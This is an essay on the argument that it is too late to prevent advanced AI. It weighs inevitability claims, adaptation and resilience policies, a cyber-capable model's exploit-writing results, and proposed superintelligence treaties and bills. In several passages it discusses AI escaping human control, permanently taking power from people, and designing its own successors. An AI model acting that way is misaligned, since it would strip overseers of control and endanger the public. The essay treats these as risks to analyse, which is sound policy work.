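# The "barn is on fire" argument: is it too late to prevent advanced AI?

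## What the argument says

The "barn is on fire" argument is an objection to proposals to stop the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents point out that powerful AI already exists. They reason that it is too late to talk of prevention, just as it is too late for fire prevention when a barn is already burning, and that the sensible thing is to prepare for what comes. This line of thought is common and has no single author. Versions of it appear in Senate hearings and newspaper columns, usually with a different metaphor.

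### The AI in question

The debate concerns general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very large collection of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step as it works through training data. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model or train it further for their own purposes. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). More training compute has generally produced more capable models, though better methods matter too. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable today. Superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, means AI that far surpasses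 the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

Whatever its faults, the barn argument starts from a sound premise, that existing AI is already formidable. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own, could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December, the best public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models, the most dangerous rating on the company's own scale. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, after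 working on it with the company's model Claude. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* describes the alarm that followed.

### Barns, horses and genies

The burning barn resembles two older metaphors, the horse that has already bolted and the genie that is out of the bottle. The genie metaphor has the longer history in AI policy. Dally (2023), in *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA*, told a US Senate subcommittee that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because companies and researchers publish their algorithms widely and anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button. NVIDIA makes chips used to train AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six of the subcommittee's AI oversight hearings from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony, and found that industry witnesses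 frequently presented AI as inevitable and that senators adopted the idea. Senator Cory Booker also used the genie metaphor.

These metaphors differ in how much people can still do. Shutting the door after a horse has bolted does nothing for that horse. A genie let out is usually supposed to be out for good, although in the *Arabian Nights* the fisherman tricks his back into its vessel. A fire is still going on, so people can contain it or put it out, and how much burns depends a good deal on what they do. Because it can spread to other buildings, they also have more reason to act than they did before it started. A burning barn is therefore an odd metaphor for the claim that nothing more can be stopped.

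The comparison to a fire also makes the argument look stronger than it is. A fire spreads by itself wherever there is fuel, but so far every larger AI model has needed people to decide to continue and to pay for chips, electricity and staff.

*AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies for AI, gives reasons to think the choice of metaphor matters, since framings affect which kinds of regulation look feasible. The list includes fire, but as a useful technology, next to electricity and the internal combustion engine. The review also cites a 2011 experiment in which readers who saw crime described as a "beast" recommended law-and-order policies, while readers who saw it described as a "virus" gave more weight to policies resembling public health. Most of the "virus" readers still preferred law and order, but by a smaller majority. A metaphor can influence a judgement without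 deciding it, which is a good reason to examine the argument's reasoning separately from the image of the burning barn.

### What "prevention" might mean

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "prevention", which people use for at least three different aims.

Preventing advanced AI could mean undoing models that already exist. This is hopeless for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, because nobody can recall all the copies or even knows where they are. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models "come with no undo button". The Chinese startup Moonshot AI released its powerful Kimi K3 model openly in mid-2026, and the Washington Examiner's *Nvidia CEO tries to quell concerns over open-source AI models and China* describes the worry this caused in Congress. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can switch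 the model off, though rivals may by then have learned that such a model is possible.

Prevention can also mean keeping dangerous abilities from spreading, for example by keeping a model that could help design a pathogen away from people who would use it that way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists work to be done at several points. Developers can filter the training data and, before release, test a model for worst-case misuse, including misuse by people who deliberately retrain it for harm. According to the same document, once the weights are public, prevention alone is not enough, and the priority shifts to tools for tracing harmful models in circulation. This kind of prevention can succeed partially, and each new model brings another opportunity for it, because developers can still hold back a dangerous ability that nobody has yet released.

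The most ambitious aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI campaigns for a ban, writes that the proposed prohibition "is not about AI in general", which Miotti considers vital for defence, science and the economy. Miotti defines superintelligence more narrowly than usual, as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. Nothing that meets either definition exists yet. The fact that Kimi K3 is already public is therefore not an objection to Miotti's proposal, which does not involve recalling it.

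### The argument in steps

With those meanings apart, the barn argument looks like this:

1. Powerful AI exists.
2. Nobody can withdraw it.
3. What exists makes more powerful AI unavoidable.
4. If something is unavoidable, effort to prevent it is wasted.

So effort should go to coping with more powerful AI.

The conclusion depends on (3) and (4). The existence of powerful AI and the impossibility of withdrawing it matter only as evidence for (3), and they are weaker evidence than they seem. A drug regulator that cannot retrieve pills people have already bought can still refuse to license a stronger version. Anyone who concludes that more advanced AI cannot be stopped because existing AI cannot be withdrawn has to explain how the existing AI brings about the more advanced AI.

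It is possible to accept (1) and (2) and go no further. Dally did so in the same testimony that used the genie metaphor, and gave the genie as a reason for international rules, which Dally said would need every major power to take part. Dally also urged special care with "frontier" models, meaning future models that would "vastly exceed" anything then in existence, so that developers would not release them before they were safe. Dally did not advocate a ban, and dismissed uncontrollable general AI as science fiction, but treated the release of future models as something people decide. Alexander Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, is a more striking case. Wang wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", and in the same post, as Common Dreams reported, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable.

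Two claims might support (3). The first is that AI now helps to build its successors. The Irish Times' *We have to manage the AI revolution* (2026) quotes a post in which Anthropic describes handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic writes that this trend, "taken far enough, and given enough compute", points towards a system able to design its own successor, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. People supply that compute, however, and Anthropic adds in the same post that slowing down, if it were possible, would likely be a good thing. The second claim is that competition prevents a slowdown. In *Man versus machine in the age of AI*, a column from September 2026, Chebaro calls the technology industry "too big to slow down" and observes that one country's slowdown is another's chance to catch up. Either claim may be right, but both are about what companies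 and governments will do with money and chips, and neither follows from the mere existence of powerful models.

The argument uses the word "unavoidable" in two senses. An eclipse is unavoidable because it will happen whatever anyone does. A price war between two shops may be "unavoidable" in the looser sense that neither owner is going to back down. Senator Richard Blumenthal was making a forecast about people when he said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush. Leach quotes this alongside a remark by Michael Rothschild, a writer who believed capitalism was inevitable, that being for or against a natural phenomenon is "a waste of time and mental energy". Rothschild's remark is step (4) in its purest form, and it is reasonable for events that people can't influence, such as eclipses.

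The argument works only if "unavoidable" has the same meaning throughout. If it means that no human action could prevent the outcome, as with an eclipse, (4) is close to true but (3) becomes extremely hard to establish. If it means that nobody with the power to stop is likely to use it, (3) is plausible but (4) fails, because pressure and persuasion help determine what people with power do. Believing that advanced AI is unavoidable can even help to make it so, because legislators who are sure that no pause will happen do not draft one.

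A low chance of success also does not make effort pointless. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) concludes that "we should certainly try to regulate it" and that the attempt will in all probability fail. These conclusions are consistent. Suppose an attempt uses resources worth *C*, has a probability *p* of working, and would avert a loss *L* if it worked. On the simplest reckoning, it is worth making whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. With a one-in-twenty chance of averting a loss a hundred times *C*, the expected benefit is five times *C*. A defender of (4) could reply that the attempt might do damage of its own, for instance by handing the lead to a reckless rival, and that *C* should include this damage. That is a serious reply, but it needs evidence about the damage, and the word "unavoidable" does not supply any.

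Step (4) is weak even when the outcome is certain, because when and how it happens can matter as much as the outcome. Everyone dies, for example, but doctors still do worthwhile work by postponing death. In the record of a 2023 U.S. Senate hearing, a member of Congress says the urgency "demands action" and a few sentences later calls AI "an inexorable flow of development", evidently seeing no conflict between the two.

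Finally, the conclusion leaves open who will do the coping. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), an essay by critics of the industry's warnings about extinction, warns readers to be wary of "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. Anyone who turns from prevention to coping will depend heavily on the companies that understand the systems best, and those companies have a financial interest in building them.

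### The fire alarm, a different dispute

Fire also appears in a different argument about AI. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full breadth of human ability. His essay drew on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five out of eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when they began to cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky took this to show that people hold back for fear of looking panicky. He argued that a fire alarm helps mainly by letting everyone know that everyone else knows it is acceptable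 to leave. He thought no development in AI would do the same, so people should act on the warning signs they can already see.

Katja Grace (2021) agreed with about half of this but disputed the account of alarms. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a fire alarm also rings, and the people surrounded by actors still stay in the room. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all of them in the restaurant, where some diners had been unwilling to leave before finishing their meals. Grace reasoned that if alarms do not reliably get people out of burning buildings, the lack of one for AI cannot be the main problem. People usually act on a danger as evidence accumulates, discussion escalates and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early. Grace conceded that this process looks unhealthy and may not be adequate.

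Events in the autumn of 2026 offered a partial test of Grace's and Yudkowsky's accounts. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that drew more than 172 million views. Within days, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX were calling for a slower pace, and President Trump was calling the warnings "a hoax". The sudden escalation seems to fit Grace's account, while the disagreement between the president and industry leaders over the warnings seems to fit Yudkowsky's, in which there is no agreed signal. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason to expect that an agreed signal will remain absent, because an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

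Yudkowsky and Grace disagree about when people will admit that there is a fire, whereas the barn argument is about what anyone can do after that. The two questions are connected because opponents of restraint (any deliberate limit on AI development, from a short pause to a lasting ban) can say that nothing is burning while the signs are arguable, and that it is too late once the signs are plain. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, evidently thinks there is an interval between the two in which Congress can still act, and puts it at "maybe a year." Even a disaster that convinced everybody might not lead to restraint. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* raises the possibility that people would respond by making society more resilient, which is what those who had already accepted the barn argument would favor.

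## The case that prevention is over

The more careful defenders of the barn argument argue that today's AI commits the world to more powerful AI, rather than relying only on the fact that powerful AI already exists. They point out that researchers have published the methods, developers have given away working models, businesses have come to depend on the technology, and any company that stops has competitors ready to take its place. There is a good deal of truth in each of these claims, but they count against different kinds of prevention.

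### Why it might be too late

William Dally based his remark about the genie on the wide publication of AI algorithms. If governments closed every AI laboratory tomorrow, the papers would still be online and thousands of engineers would still know the methods. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods. They add that even the high cost of training a leading model is insignificant to a government or a rich company. Better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering that cost.

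In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thinks the formula for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from the right combination of data and computation, and that its creation probably became inevitable when humanity invented the transistor.

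For these reasons, people can't be stopped from ever again building a model like today's. But nobody has built superintelligence, so nobody has published a working method for it, and it is uncertain how far present methods will lead. Amodei's formula also requires enormous quantities of chips to train a leading model, and nobody can download chips. In the same essay, he proposes slowing authoritarian countries "for a few years" by denying them chips and the machines that make them. So he believes that outsiders who control the hardware can hold back a developer who knows the formula.

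Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and it is harder to deal with than knowledge because a copy works at once. In 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of its GLM-5.2 model. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* identifies the licence as MIT, which lets anyone copy, alter and resell the model. Abilities also spread without open releases, because reproducing them gets cheaper. Helen Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that an ability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

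Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, distinguishes between two aims a government might have. The first is to keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, away from everyone who might abuse it. This requires watching more people and more machines every year. Toner imagines a world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to monitor anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces in the soil. The second aim is to control whoever is building the most capable model in the world. This is much more realistic, because such a model needs a cluster that may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Toner says that the case against nonproliferation (keeping an ability from spreading) does not extend to this second aim. Open weights and falling costs are therefore strong evidence that existing abilities will spread,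 but much weaker evidence that nobody can prevent superintelligence, at least until falling costs bring it within reach of smaller clusters.

As people come to depend on a technology, they gain an interest in keeping it. Leach cites the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that people have the most freedom over a technology when they first introduce it, because their choices later become "strongly fixed in material equipment, economic investment, and social habit". This process seems well advanced with AI. Leach quotes a McKinsey figure that about 78% of American businesses use AI for at least one purpose. Amodei writes that data centres already account for a substantial fraction of US economic growth, which ties the finances of technology companies to the interests of the government, and that there are "literally trillions of dollars per year" to be made. He argues that AI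 is so valuable that it is very difficult for civilisation to restrain it at all, which he calls "the trap".

The 78% figure is less impressive than it looks, since it counts firms in which only one team uses a chatbot. More importantly, dependence on existing AI is only a reason to keep existing AI. A ban on superintelligence would leave a hospital's transcription software running. Investment is a bigger obstacle to prevention. People who pay for data centres expect future models to earn the money back, so they would lose heavily from a halt and can afford to lobby against one. That makes restraint expensive and politically difficult, but not impossible.

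Another claim is that if one laboratory stops, another will take its place. Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend this claim most thoroughly in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate entire jobs. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way.

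Their main evidence is that people working independently often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. By their estimate, enough computing power to train a GPT-4-level model first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 just two years later.

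These coincidences are good evidence that no inventor is indispensable, and so that one laboratory's withdrawal changes little. But nobody had forbidden Hall and Héroult to smelt aluminium, so we can learn almost nothing from such cases about a rule that binds every laboratory. The GPT-4 example suggests that such a rule could work by restricting chips, because on this account the model could not be built until the chips were available. Barnett and colleagues answer that prevention fails whenever a technology offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They admit that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample" and explain it by the decades or centuries that cloning would take to bring benefits. They also concede that barriers can cause delay. Their determinism covers what humanity will build but not when, which is presumably why the essay ends by inviting software engineers to "help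 accelerate the inevitable".

### Scouts and accelerationists

The podcast episode *The Scouts* (The Last Invention, 2025) uses the name "AI scouts" for people who expect much more powerful AI and fear what it may do, but want society to prepare for it. Its guests were Liv Boeree, a poker champion and game theorist, and William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the effective altruism movement. MacAskill's best guess was that AI with the full breadth of human ability would arrive in the early 2030s. The dangers they discussed included engineered pandemics, loss of control over AI, and political risks. If machines can do all economically useful work, ordinary people lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed, and an army of robots trained to obey one person would not refuse to take part in a coup.

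Even so, the scouts hold that it "would be very bad" never to build superintelligence. It could help cure diseases and relieve poverty, so they would rather find a safe route without years or decades of delay. Their objection is that stopping for good would sacrifice too much, which doesn't apply to a short pause. Unlike the barn argument, it could be true whether or not stopping is possible.

According to Boeree, some leaders of AI laboratories would like to test their products for longer, but carry on because they fear losing their engineers to a competitor with better products. She says hostile rhetoric between the United States and China adds fuel to "an already completely out of control fire". But she concludes that governments should respond by exhausting every diplomatic option, as they did when they cut their nuclear arsenals.

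Accelerationists want to speed up AI, not contain it. They believe doing so is "not only inevitable but morally necessary", according to the description of the next episode of The Last Invention, *The Accelerationists* (2025). Its guests included Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and Guillaume Verdon, who posts online as Beff Jezos. Barnett and colleagues are also accelerationists. They expect full automation to produce vast material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, so they believe every year of delay harms people.

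In that case, the claim that full automation is inevitable adds little to their argument. People should want full automation if it is as good as Barnett and colleagues expect, even if they could prevent it, and its being inevitable would be no reason to bring it forward if it would be a catastrophe. They disagree with the scouts about how dangerous the technology is and how long it is worth waiting in order to take more care.

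Amodei is closer to the scouts. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended his essay to Fortune readers more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei wants democracies to use chip controls to build a lead over authoritarian rivals, then "spend" that lead on developing AI more carefully. By autumn 2026 he was among the company heads calling for a slower pace, so even his view that prevention is "untenable" was somewhat flexible.

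### What preparation would involve

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They propose complementing such control with adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of diffusion. This means changing the world around the AI while the AI and its availability stay the same. For example, if criminals can use a model to write perfect fraudulent emails, a company can require a second employee to approve every large payment.

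A dangerous ability usually becomes clearly foreseeable in the leading models some time before it is available to everyone. Toner calls this gap an adaptation buffer. If testers see an ability coming in January, a laboratory's model acquires it in July, and an open-weight model matches it the following July, defenders have eighteen months to adapt. They can lengthen the buffer by forecasting the ability sooner or delaying its general release. Toner therefore supports keeping new abilities private for months or years, but rejects trying to do so indefinitely.

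Testing marks the start of the buffer. Toner praises the trials in which AI companies measure how much their models help people make biological weapons, and judged that the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens. The time could be used to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many pathogens at once. For computer systems, Toner suggests teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face, and building the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything comparable.

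Narayanan and Kapoor call their programme resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Most of it consists of "no regret" policies, which would be worth having however AI turns out, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They recommend training, compensation and a stronger safety net for people who lose their jobs. Amodei would add private philanthropy, and thinks that those at the forefront of the AI boom should be willing to give away their wealth. The resilience programme also includes support for competition and open models, which spread the means of defence, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

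Almost nothing else on these lists conflicts with restraint. A country can stockpile masks and also sign a treaty against superintelligence. Preparation replaces prevention only if there is too little money or political attention for both, or if only preparation can still work.

That last condition is doubtful. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that restrictions can gain a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind the leaders. They urge governments to invest in resilience instead. But they call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming", because resilience needs legislators, agencies, hospitals and utilities to work together, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a handful of companies. Anyone who dismisses a pause because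 governments will never agree to it should, by the same standard, doubt that they will prepare.

### An example: AI that finds software flaws

A real adaptation buffer opened in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company had used the model to find thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave access and $100 million in free credits to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their products first. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #2*, thought all the alternatives "vastly worse".

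Mythos Preview was far better at attacks than the model before it, Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave both models known crashes in part of the Firefox browser and counted how often each could turn a crash into a working attack. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 trials out of 250 and Mythos Preview in 181. Anthropic had switched off some of the browser's defences, so the results overstate the danger to an ordinary user, but both models had the same advantage.

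Defenders found flaws faster than they could check or fix them. Anthropic used Mythos to scan 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible flaws. Outside security firms had time to check 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726. The projects' maintainers received 1,596 reports and had completed 97 fixes by 22 May. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check the work. Defenders also couldn't rely on Mythos to decide which flaws to fix first, because its severity ratings were too high for 13 of the 27 flaws that were also rated independently.

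Meanwhile the ability was spreading, some parts of it much faster than others. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that small open models could reproduce much of Anthropic's showcase analysis once researchers had shown them the relevant code, a much easier task than searching a whole program. By mid-year, GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Claude models at detecting one common type of flaw, at a cost of about 17 cents per flaw found. The co-founder of the firm that ran this test told SC Media that no open-weight model was anywhere near Mythos at producing working attacks. But OpenAI had already overtaken Mythos Preview on one test of that skill, and Anthropic expected many other companies to match it within six to twelve months.

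Later in the year, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini tested eight models in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* by having them look for 15 flaws that the maintainers of a small web application had recently repaired. The open models still did worse than the best closed ones, but by a narrow and shrinking margin. In October, so many critical flaws in widely used software were disclosed that people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, noted reports that emergency responders were under strain and took this as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now trying to patch the internet. Lambert also expected the surge in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

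Defenders did get some use out of the buffer, but they had it because a company chose to hold a model back, which is itself a form of restraint. They could also have used more time, since many confirmed flaws were still unrepaired. With superintelligence, there might be no such buffer. Mythos was dangerous mainly in the hands of attackers, who had to wait for access to a similar model. A system that escaped human control could do its damage from the first laboratory to build it, and defenders would have only as much warning as forecasters had given them. Toner is "much less sanguine" about adapting to that kind of danger, and also doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

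### Critics who see no fire

Some opponents of a ban do not ask whether it is too late, because they do not believe there is an emergency. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), published in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, made the case for prohibition. A reply in Persuasion the following month rejected three assumptions behind it: that intelligence can be measured and compared between people and machines, that AI will soon be able to improve itself without limit, and that it will develop goals of its own. The reply argued that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, that chatbots that write code are the latest step in decades of computers translating instructions into programs, and that real processes eventually reach a point where no further improvement is possible. It still favoured regulation, with independent experts who monitor,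 test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

AI improvement will probably level off somewhere, but nothing in the argument about limits shows that this will happen before people lose control. The history of programming languages is not very reassuring either, because a compiler translates what a programmer has already decided, whereas Anthropic describes giving AI a growing share of the work of developing new AI.

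Other critics grant more about what AI can do. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert and entrepreneur, thinks something like human-level general intelligence may already exist, but he tells Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All* that extinction by AI is "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow". The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, and that if the trend continues, some later model will be more intelligent than people. This addresses the worry about definitions, but it still relies on extrapolating the trend.

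Evidence that AI is dangerous ought to change these critics' minds about a ban, but it wouldn't sway someone who already accepts the danger and thinks it is too late. One person can also hold both positions. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, software engineer Ian Duncan (2026) compares extinction by AI to a planet-killing asteroid, too improbable to build a civilisation's policy around, and one of the essay's headings is "The genie isn't going back in the bottle". Duncan worries more about cheap AI-powered hacking of power and water systems, many of which rely on communication standards from 1979 and the early 1990s that have no encryption.

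Narayanan and Kapoor are in a similar position, since they expect AI to develop like other important technologies and reject the idea that superintelligence is imminent. They concede that if future AI were superintelligent, limiting the number of people who control it would seem an appealing and "possibly even a necessary" measure. Their preference for resilience depends on the belief that no such system is coming, so someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable cannot borrow their programme on the same grounds.

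## The case for stopping what has not been built

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence can accept nearly everything in the barn argument about existing AI, because they think the main danger comes from future systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, list mass unemployment, new biological weapons and police-state oppression among the risks of more powerful AI. They think humanity could probably survive these, but do not expect it to survive an AI that could permanently take power away from people. Nobody has built such a system, so stopping it would still be prevention.

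Some campaigners also use the image of fire against the barn argument. They say that people whose house is burning put out the fire first, and only then look for embers, find out how it started and decide whether to use the stove again. They are answering critics who will not consider stopping AI until someone explains how long the halt would last, what researchers would do with the time and who would decide to resume. The campaigners say these questions can wait until the immediate danger is over, when more people can help answer them.

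The fire image is a limited guide to policy. Putting out a house fire costs little compared with letting it burn, and everyone can see when it is out. Halting AI would cost investors a great deal of money and might deprive sick people of new treatments, and governments would have to maintain the halt for years against people with strong reasons to break it. They could hardly do that without first agreeing on what they were stopping.

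Superintelligence does not exist yet, so it cannot be what is on fire. The two replies are consistent if the fire is the race between AI companies and superintelligence is a fuel tank that the flames have not reached. Firefighters would try to protect the tank even though the barn was already burning.

### Two conditions for lifting a ban

In October 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The signatories included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until there was also "strong public buy-in".

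The signatories were asking for a pause, not necessarily a permanent ban. It would end only once researchers agreed that they could control a superintelligence and the public accepted building one. Even if researchers agreed, the public could still refuse, perhaps because people did not want to lose their jobs to it. The statement leaves open who would judge whether a consensus existed, and how a government would recognise a forbidden project before it was finished.

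*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) had gone into much more detail that March. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to prevent artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence. He defines general intelligence as combining high autonomy, broad scope and great competence, all at or above the level of the most capable people. A chess program is extremely competent but can do only one thing. Aguirre thinks that AI becomes uncontrollable, and able to replace people wholesale, when it combines all three properties. Developers could therefore go on building what he calls Tool AI, which might be superb at designing drugs, for example, but would stay under human direction.

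Under Aguirre's plan, companies would have to measure and report the computing power they used to train and run their models. Governments would cap both amounts, by law and through security features in the chips themselves, similar to those in modern phones. The cap on running a model would limit how quickly it could operate. Anyone who built a system with all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, and the most capable systems would need guarantees of safety before development began. Liability could not compensate anyone after human extinction, but it might lead companies and their insurers to avoid systems that come close to having all three properties.

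Existing products have moved closer to Aguirre's line since he drew it. In early 2025 he could describe general-purpose systems as needing constant human oversight, but that description hardly fits the AI agents of late 2026.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In November 2025 they published the text of a possible international agreement, with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead it because most frontier development takes place there, and they would persuade or pressure other countries to join.

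The central rule is a limit on training compute:

| Computation used | What the agreement would require |
|---|---|
| Less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

The upper limit was below the state of the art even then. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using all of these models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

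To make the limit enforceable, the proposal would also restrict hardware. Nobody would be allowed to keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100s, a type of NVIDIA chip made for data centres, outside a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. The number follows from the training limits. Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second. At that rate, a hidden cluster could reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring is required, in about a week, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, where training is prohibited.

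Countries would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster and bring it into a facility that inspectors could visit. Large data centres could stay where they were, remain privately owned, and keep running existing models. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

Before a monitored training run, the developer would have to disclose the code, the data and the expected amount of computation. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the site, and either side could refuse permission. The two governments would also make up the agreement's executive council, each with a veto. A technical body would coordinate inspections and maintain the list of approved methods. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change could last more than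 thirty days only with the council's consent. The vetoes would make it hard for one government to loosen the rules for its own benefit, but they would also let either government obstruct the other's harmless projects.

Limits on computation would not be enough alone, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same ability with less training compute. The agreement would therefore also forbid research that advances general AI towards superintelligence, with exemptions for safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because a ban on large training runs alone would encourage everyone to look for ways to do more with small ones.

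The halt might last for decades. It would end when the dangers were no longer catastrophic, which might require years of success in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. They concede that the political will for their agreement did not exist in 2025, and suggest governments start with transparency and confidence-building measures.

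### The bills

Britain was the first country to have a bill against superintelligence before its parliament. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, wrote the draft, called the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The draft defines superintelligence by its possible effects, with no fixed limit on computation. It would forbid any system that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, displace or circumvent the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

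The draft also covers the precursors to superintelligence, because a prosecutor could not safely wait for such a system to appear. The government would monitor the main suppliers of AI computing power. Developers would have to take precautions against improving a model's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology independently. Automating AI research would be a crime with the same maximum penalties as building superintelligence: life imprisonment for individuals and, for companies, a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Defendants could not excuse deliberate development by showing that they meant well or had followed a voluntary safety code.

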